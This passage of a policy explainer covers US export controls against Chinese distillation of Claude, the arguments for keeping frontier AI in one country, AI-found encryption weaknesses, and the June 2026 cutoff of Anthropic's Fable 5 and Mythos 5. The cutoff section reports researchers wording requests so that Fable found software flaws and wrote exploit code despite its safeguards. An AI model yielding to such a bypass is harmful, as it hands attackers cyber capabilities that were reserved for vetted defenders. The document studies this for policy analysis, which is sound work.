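The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to the Entity List without waiting for Congress, but according to Zhou, it had not done so over distillation by mid-October. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party were still recommending that the government penalize companies that illicitly extract capabilities.

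A Just Security article argues for blacklisting because a company that loses some accounts can buy more. It predicts that Chinese developers will continue distilling until they face serious consequences. It favors starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions if that fails.

Zhipu's experience suggests that the first step may not be enough, because a company on the Entity List can still obtain Claude's answers and train strong models. The House committees point out that Zhipu is already on the list, yet Anthropic says the company distilled Claude this summer, and Zhipu has since released some of the world's best open-weight models. However, Zhipu was not put on the list for distillation, so its case does not show how a company would respond if it could get off the list by stopping.

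Financial sanctions would hurt more, including in the United States. American companies that use Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep doing so, and the House committees found that such use is widespread and hard to track. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to the sanctioned developers. Sanctions also cannot remove already published weights from circulation, and other Chinese companies can build on them.

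David Sacks, the former White House adviser who accused DeepSeek in 2025, has suggested that companies' defenses may make government action less urgent. Zhou reports that Anthropic said in October that its new measures had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. If so, sanctions would add less than they would have in the spring. But sanctions could still matter for American developers with weaker defenses, and distillers can still learn a good deal from summaries and final answers.

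### Rented chips abroad

The strictest measure so far, the November 2026 rule on computing that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, does not mention distillation among its aims. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

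Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Overseas subsidiaries of those companies count too. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which the government calculates for each chip like this:

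$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which counts as roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing the chips between two buildings.

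An H800 has about the same processing performance as an H200, so the 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning come to about 8 million units and would fall under the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train the base model, V3, come to about 32 million and would exceed it. Fine-tuning a small model on Claude's answers takes far fewer chips than either. The rule therefore mainly restricts the base models and very large training runs that distillation cannot replace, while allowing enough chips for distillation itself.

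Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so details may change. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

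The same rule formally abolished most of a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had never enforced. This removed a category of export controls on AI model weights. Access to Claude became subject to export controls by other means in June 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US Commerce Department officials and Chinese regulators met in Chengdu in July to discuss distillation. According to AsiaOne, China offered to act against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

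That offer may do little to help American developers. Copyright probably does not cover Claude's answers, and the trade-secret argument is untested, so China could act against all the intellectual-property theft it recognizes and still permit distillation. A promise to act against fraudulent accounts would be more useful, because both governments could agree on what counts as a false identity without agreeing on who owns a model's output.

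China has publicly rejected the accusations. On July 27, responding to reports that US officials were considering sanctions, the Ministry of Commerce called the American approach "AI hegemony". According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. The ministry's claim that the accusations lack a legal basis is reasonable for distillation itself, but the ministry does not address the false accounts.

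Since then, the two presidents have talked more about AI safety than about copying. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

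These agreements cover safety and military use and do not settle whether Chinese companies may train on American models' answers. The rule on overseas data centers took effect the day the two leaders met.

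## What is the case for keeping the most capable models in one country?

The American measures against distillation reflect a wider belief that the most capable models should stay in the United States, or at least among its allies. People defend that belief with four arguments. Each supports a different policy, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

"Keeping a model in the country" can mean three things. A developer can keep the weights secret but sell access to the model worldwide. It can refuse to serve customers abroad, as Anthropic does in China and Russia. Or it can limit the model to its own staff and perhaps a few approved partners. A developer can keep the weights secret without imposing either of the other restrictions, but refusing service abroad achieves little if anyone can download the weights.

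### Fewer holders, fewer attackers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, compares controlling dangerous AI to keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable enough model could help a small group carry out an attack that it could not manage alone, such as spreading a virus or shutting down a power grid.
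2. If enough people have a copy of the model, some of them will try.
3. Nobody can recall the copies afterward.
4. Therefore only a few well-guarded organizations should hold copies.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also counts the spread of biological and cyber weapons to small groups among the main dangers of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

A simple formula shows why the number of holders matters:

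$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Here *p* is the chance that one holder attempts an attack in a given year, *n* is the number of holders, and *P* is the chance of at least one attempt. If *p* is one in a thousand, ten holders give a 1 percent chance and a thousand holders give 63 percent. Real holders differ and influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration.

The people who count toward *n* are those who can use the model without supervision, mainly those with a copy of the weights. The argument therefore supports keeping weights secret but gives little reason to turn away foreign users. An attacker may live in the United States, and a Chinese company that guarded its weights and screened its users would meet the same standard as an American company that did so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves think the United States and China share an interest in keeping such systems from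 terrorists.

A company can also restrict a capability based on the user's identity rather than their country. OpenAI said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The hardest problem for this argument is that *n* grows even if the first developer guards its model perfectly. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost after *t* years is:

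$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{4^t}$$

A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $16 million to match three years later, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want society to rely more on resilience, meaning defenses that still work when attackers have good models, and call it the most neglected part of managing AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that trying to stop the technology from spreading concentrates power and makes society more fragile.

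This is a reason not to rely on restriction for long, but a delay still gives defenders time to prepare. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). That time would help a hospital less if the restriction also kept its security staff from using the best tools.

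### A lead that might last

The military argument is about which government gets powerful AI first. Amodei set it out in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would bring extremely rapid advances in science and technology, including military technology.
2. Such AI could help to make still smarter AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one.
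3. China's government has violated human rights and acted aggressively abroad, and would be less restrained if it matched the United States in AI.
4. Therefore the United States and its allies should reach such AI first and prevent China from catching up.

Amodei expected that this level of AI would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could also get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. He did not expect that balance to last indefinitely, because China could probably direct more of its talent and money toward military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought this lead might last but said it was unclear whether it would.

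Amodei's conclusion was about chips. A country that can buy Claude's answers but not advanced chips still depends on Anthropic, except to the extent that it can use the answers to train its own models. In a footnote, he added that the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should benefit from AI in fields such as science and medicine. On that reasoning, Anthropic should refuse to serve a foreign weapons maker but has little reason to refuse a foreign hospital, although its rules exclude both if they are in China.

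404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized the essay's aim in broader terms, as a preference for living under all-powerful American-owned AI rather than Chinese-owned AI.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the argument's own premises against it in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). If a lead in AI could bring permanent military dominance, a rival that believes this has a strong reason to act before the lead becomes permanent, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's data centers or even starting a war. The more convincing the second premise is, the greater this danger becomes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, even though it favors restricting access to dangerous AI, similarly predicts that a country openly seeking AI dominance will face espionage, then cyberattacks on its training runs, and possibly physical strikes on its data centers.

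Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both countries do best if both hold back but each will race if it expects the other to. The table gives one country's outcomes, with made-up values from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, this country should do so too when:

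$$4q + 1(1 - q) > 3q + 2(1 - q)$$

This simplifies to *q* > ½. With these values, each country should hold back if it thinks the other probably will, so inspections that raise *q* could end the race. The result depends on racing alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5 because the winner could dominate safely, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a country could win such a race without losing control of its AI or provoking an attack.

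The military argument also assumes that the country in the lead will remain a democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems might replace them. One of the paper's three main risks is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, which happens when a company or government withholds its best model. Amodei accepts part of this objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he includes AI companies among those who might misuse such power.

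One remedy is to give legislators, courts and auditors access to equally capable models. These institutions can use a model without holding its weights, so this need not add many of the unsupervised copies at issue in the misuse argument.

### Time to be careful

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supports an American lead partly for the sake of safety. The argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) is that:

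1. Making a very capable model safe takes work that slows its developer down.
2. A developer with a rival close behind cannot afford the delay.
3. A developer with a comfortable lead can.
4. Therefore the leader should protect its lead, so that it has time to spend on safety.

*The Adolescence of Technology* similarly proposes that democracies slow China down by denying it chips and use the extra time to develop AI more carefully. Distillation reduces that extra time, because a follower can catch up faster by training on the leader's answers.

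Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already examined the idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each developer chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that developer wins. Safety slows progress, and a developer that abandons it completely gains one unit. The leader starts Δ units ahead. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a developer minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

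Suppose there are two developers and each knows how far along the other is. To overtake a leader that chooses safety level *s*, the follower must choose a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

$$s - \Delta \le (1 - e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

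The leader can safely choose any level of caution up to Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. A longer lead allows more caution, as Aschenbrenner argues. But suppose that restrictions increase the lead to 0.4 and also raise the rival's enmity to 0.8. The safety level then falls to 0.5, and disaster becomes more likely despite the longer lead.

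The values of Δ and *e* for real countries are unknown, so the model cannot predict which effect would be larger. But it does show that people who defend restriction on safety grounds have to consider how the excluded country will react.

A more immediate problem is that the United States has several leading developers. Restricting China may increase the American lead over China, but it doesn't increase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. If those two are almost level, each still has a reason to cut corners on safety, even if every Chinese developer is years behind. Amodei answers that laws and industry standards can restrain competition among companies within democracies. The argument from time therefore depends on domestic rules as much as on foreign restrictions, because without those rules perhaps no developer would use the extra months for safety.

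The lead is also short, averaging seven months according to Epoch AI. That is enough time to test a model thoroughly or repair a known fault, but probably not to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

### Something to trade

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies first secure a clear lead in powerful AI, then offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Once the United States was clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would have it offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept common safety standards and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

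The premises are that other countries want access to the best models, that they cannot get anything nearly as good elsewhere, and that they trust the coalition to keep supplying it. If all three are true, the coalition can trade access for safety rules. A country would accept the offer only if:

$$A - R > B$$

*A* is the value of access, *R* is the value lost by following the rules, and *B* is the value of the best alternative. The coalition can therefore demand rules only if *R* is at most *A* − *B*. When a country can download a Chinese open-weight model that is only a few months behind, *B* is close to *A*, and the coalition can ask for very little.

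Restriction can also raise *B* by encouraging excluded countries to build their own models. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb. Britain started its own program, tested a bomb in 1952, and had a hydrogen bomb by the time the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. For most of those years, the United States had less influence over the British program than it might have had as a partner. AI developers can move faster than Britain did, because much of the research is public and some strong models are free.

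The third premise became weaker in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. A government deciding whether to accept permanent rules in exchange for access will want to know how easily the US could end that access.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes sharing ownership instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Private companies would develop the most advanced AI under the host government's rules, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would gain from the companies' success, which should make them less eager to race against the companies or sabotage them. They could also have some say through their votes.

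Bostrom's proposal to let foreigners own shares would address the fear of losing money better than the fear of losing a war. A shareholder in Brazil might get dividends without getting access to the model, and the host government would still control the data centers. China also has reason to doubt that its shares would be safe in a crisis, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The proposal might work better with countries that already trust the host than with China, the rival that matters most to the military argument.

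### Which argument supports which restriction

| Argument | Keeping weights secret | Refusing service abroad | Refusing release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Strong support, since copies escape supervision | Weak support, since attackers live everywhere | Strong support for a dangerous ability until defenses are ready |
| Military balance | Strong support, since a rival could use the weights directly | Support for refusing armies and weapons makers | Some support, but it gives a few people exclusive power |
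| Time | Strong support, since stolen weights end the lead | Some support if it reduces distillation | Support for a delay long enough to test the model |
| Bargaining | Strong support, since nobody pays for a free model | Support for a credible threat to refuse, not for permanent refusal | Little support, since there is nothing to sell |

All four arguments support keeping the weights of the most capable models secret rather than publishing them, whichever country the company is from. None of them gives much reason to refuse an ordinary foreign customer who only wants answers.

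Distillation somewhat strengthens the case for refusing such customers, especially if copies lack the original's safeguards. But Anthropic's refusal to serve China did not prevent the reported campaigns to distill Claude.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

These arguments apply to a real secret, a recent discovery about encryption. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company, during its own tests of unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, the companies want everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

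The companies told the US government first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the matter had been discussed privately since the summer and that Google, to a lesser extent, had also reported faster progress than expected. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The United States told Britain about the discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare also received a briefing, according to a post by its chief executive, Matthew Prince, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The public heard on December 2, when the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch immediately.

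The two companies have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds, was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders can test some attacks by running the code, while subtler ones require experts to examine the mathematics. The companies' secrecy prevents both kinds of check, although the chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discovery was new and valid.

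Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

The December secrecy fits the misuse argument well, because a criminal could use the methods and the public needs time to switch. But it has little to do with borders, since American customers cannot get the methods either and the models that found the weaknesses had not been released in any country. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. Refusing to serve customers in Singapore or Brazil would add almost no protection.

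It also partly fits the argument from time. If the American companies found the weaknesses in the summer and a Chinese developer could find them seven months later, it would do so in early 2027. Seven months is the average lag on a general index, however, and may not apply to cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, though about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. A lead of this length might protect the companies' most critical systems but leave many others exposed.

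Switching to new encryption cannot protect messages already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted material to read later. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so early knowledge of a weakness could help it read other countries' messages. УНН's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico's coverage, describes European experts' fear of depending on American intelligence. To them, the military advantage that Amodei wants democracies to share looks like one that only the United States would have.

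Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in support of their own position.

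The discovery supports Goldwasser's argument, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. There is some evidence from China too. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings about proposed Chinese encryption standards. They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 of these, including 25 critical ones, and a model from Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63. Flaws in experimental designs like these are probably easier to find than a weakness in methods experts have studied for decades, so the findings show that Chinese developers are working on the problem but not that they are about to solve it.

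The US government may want to limit this line of research as well as keep it secret. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies did so. *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering strict conditions on cryptographic research with AI. The NSA disputes that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

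A pause would be harder to defend than keeping the methods secret. Pausing would reduce what a thief could steal, but it could leave the United States unaware of further weaknesses until someone else found them.

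## What happened when the US cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that people around the world were already using. Anthropic had released both on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

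At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

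| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump orders a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
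| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 8 | OpenAI reportedly gets the government's approval for a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

### When does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain transactions, starting immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

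The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in California, the rule treats this as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign under the rule.

The engineer can take away a chip design and use it, but it is less clear what a foreign customer of Fable receives that could count as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might be controlling.

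| The supposed export | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who could obtain such answers | The letter named whole models and no particular kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

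The order makes sense only on the third reading, which has the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on when letting foreigners use their software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

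Commerce could reply that access amounts to a transfer of technology because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates this reply and compares distillation to recovering the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into the object code that computers run. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. Distillation recovers even less, since the student model never gets the teacher model's weights. The risk of distillation might justify limits on foreigners who send requests in bulk, but it does not make a single question from a lawyer in Toronto an export of Fable.

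Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and one concerning exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking skills give the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for extending it to every foreign person regardless of country.

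Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, made similar arguments when it sued on June 23. A week later, the government withdrew the controls that the company wanted the court to overturn.

### The flaw in Fable's safeguards

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic later said the restrictions came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and computing suppliers. The researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable identified flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

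This could have been serious because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable's safeguards could use the hacking capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The two sides disagreed about how far the researchers had got past those safeguards.

According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after it refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. No tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

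Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government could easily check it. If it is right, foreigners could already get everything in the report from a Chinese model, so the order withheld none of it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout, even though it had completed the same simulated network attack as an earlier Mythos model, if less reliably. The test is weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could have got from Fable by developing the technique further.

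Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the flaws described in the report, so the change may have done little to limit access to that particular skill.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quicker warnings about ways around their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The ratings are based on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could discover it. *US lifts restrictions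 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

As published, these commitments don't treat foreign users differently from Americans, and both groups regained access to the same Fable. If a better filter was enough to solve the problem, the government could have asked for one without a rule about nationality, although the threat of such a rule may have helped it get the filter.

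Many people suspected the government had another motive. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar skills. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials had been seriously frightened and thought they were using the law against a company they disliked.

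That explanation became less convincing in late June, when the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials may have been worried about cyberattacks and also quicker to compel Anthropic than to compel a company they got on with.

The government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an official assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision because the law did not require them to. When lawmakers asked who had done the assessment, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap,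 but Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the assessment.

### Sorting users by passport

An online service can usually determine where a connection comes from and which country issued a payment card, but not the user's nationality. A German working in Boston on a temporary visa looks much like an American living there, and an American in Berlin looks much like a German. Anthropic would have needed to check immigration papers as well as passports, because a German with permanent residence in the United States was allowed to use Fable.

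Anthropic could have blocked everyone and restored access to Americans as they proved their status. But it describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and many users reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of users. With such controls, a bank that used Fable to answer questions on its help page would have to ask customers for proof of citizenship before they could ask about a mortgage.

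When Commerce began to restore access, it largely stopped restricting it by nationality. In a letter of June 26, it allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, along with "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. According to Bove, the list has over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access.

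Approving organizations is much easier than approving individuals. An organization has a contract and an address, and it already knows who works for it. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies depends on similar information. But approving organizations suits a specialist tool like Mythos better than a public one like Fable, whose users often don't belong to an organization that could vouch for them.

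A nationality check would also have blocked honest foreign users, such as Canadians, more reliably than distillers, because Chinese developers were already reaching Claude through false accounts.

### What customers and allies lost

In India, Kohli (2026) complained in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model businesses had built their workflows on had disappeared overnight. This exaggerates the practical damage, since Fable had been on sale for three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. The greater shock was that the government could cut off access at all. De Mooy (2026) observed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that every university, health system and bank building on such models now knew that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier without warning.

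People who defend computer systems probably lost more, because Mythos 5 had skills that older models lacked. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic affairs, argued that it hurt defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies' cyber capabilities also suffered. American defenders got Mythos back first. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including those abroad.

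The cutoff came three days before leaders of the Group of Seven, a club of large democracies, met in France. At the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron sought a way around it that would give "trusted partners" in allied countries access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that Europeans' safe use of the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the US because their financial systems are interconnected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). This is a good argument on security grounds, since a flaw that a French bank can't find may also expose the American banks it deals with.

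Other Europeans concluded that they could not rely on Washington. Some members of the European Parliament spoke of a "kill switch". *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published on June 15 by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the order as a further step toward making such cutoffs normal. Christakis (2026) objected in *The Anthropic episode* that, whether the order was a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one, nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe.

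Christakis seems right about the intention, since the order didn't single out any ally and in practice shut out Americans too. But a European hospital that depends on an American model has the same problem whatever Washington intended. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute of International Relations said in The Edge Singapore that the cutoff "materialises a risk that had been on everyone's mind".

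In Hong Kong, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control on specific AI models. The warnings that the order would help China came from American analysts. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk advisory company RANE, said such restrictions could help Chinese rivals win in foreign markets. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argued more generally that strict controls lead buyers to accept inferior alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them.

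Eighteen days was too short to test this, because large organizations take months to change suppliers. Customers also had good reason to wait, since both sides had said almost at once that they wanted a quick settlement. No one knows whether the order prevented an attack, because attackers might never have obtained the bypass even without the order.

Defenders of restriction could fairly add that their policy was never tested. For two weeks in June, nobody outside Anthropic and the government had these models, so the United States gained no advantage. A restriction announced months ahead, with time to build identity checks, might have worked better, but it would also have given distillers and foreign governments time to prepare.

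### From one order to a system of review

Ten days before the cutoff, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

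OpenAI had planned an open release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request, it gave the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

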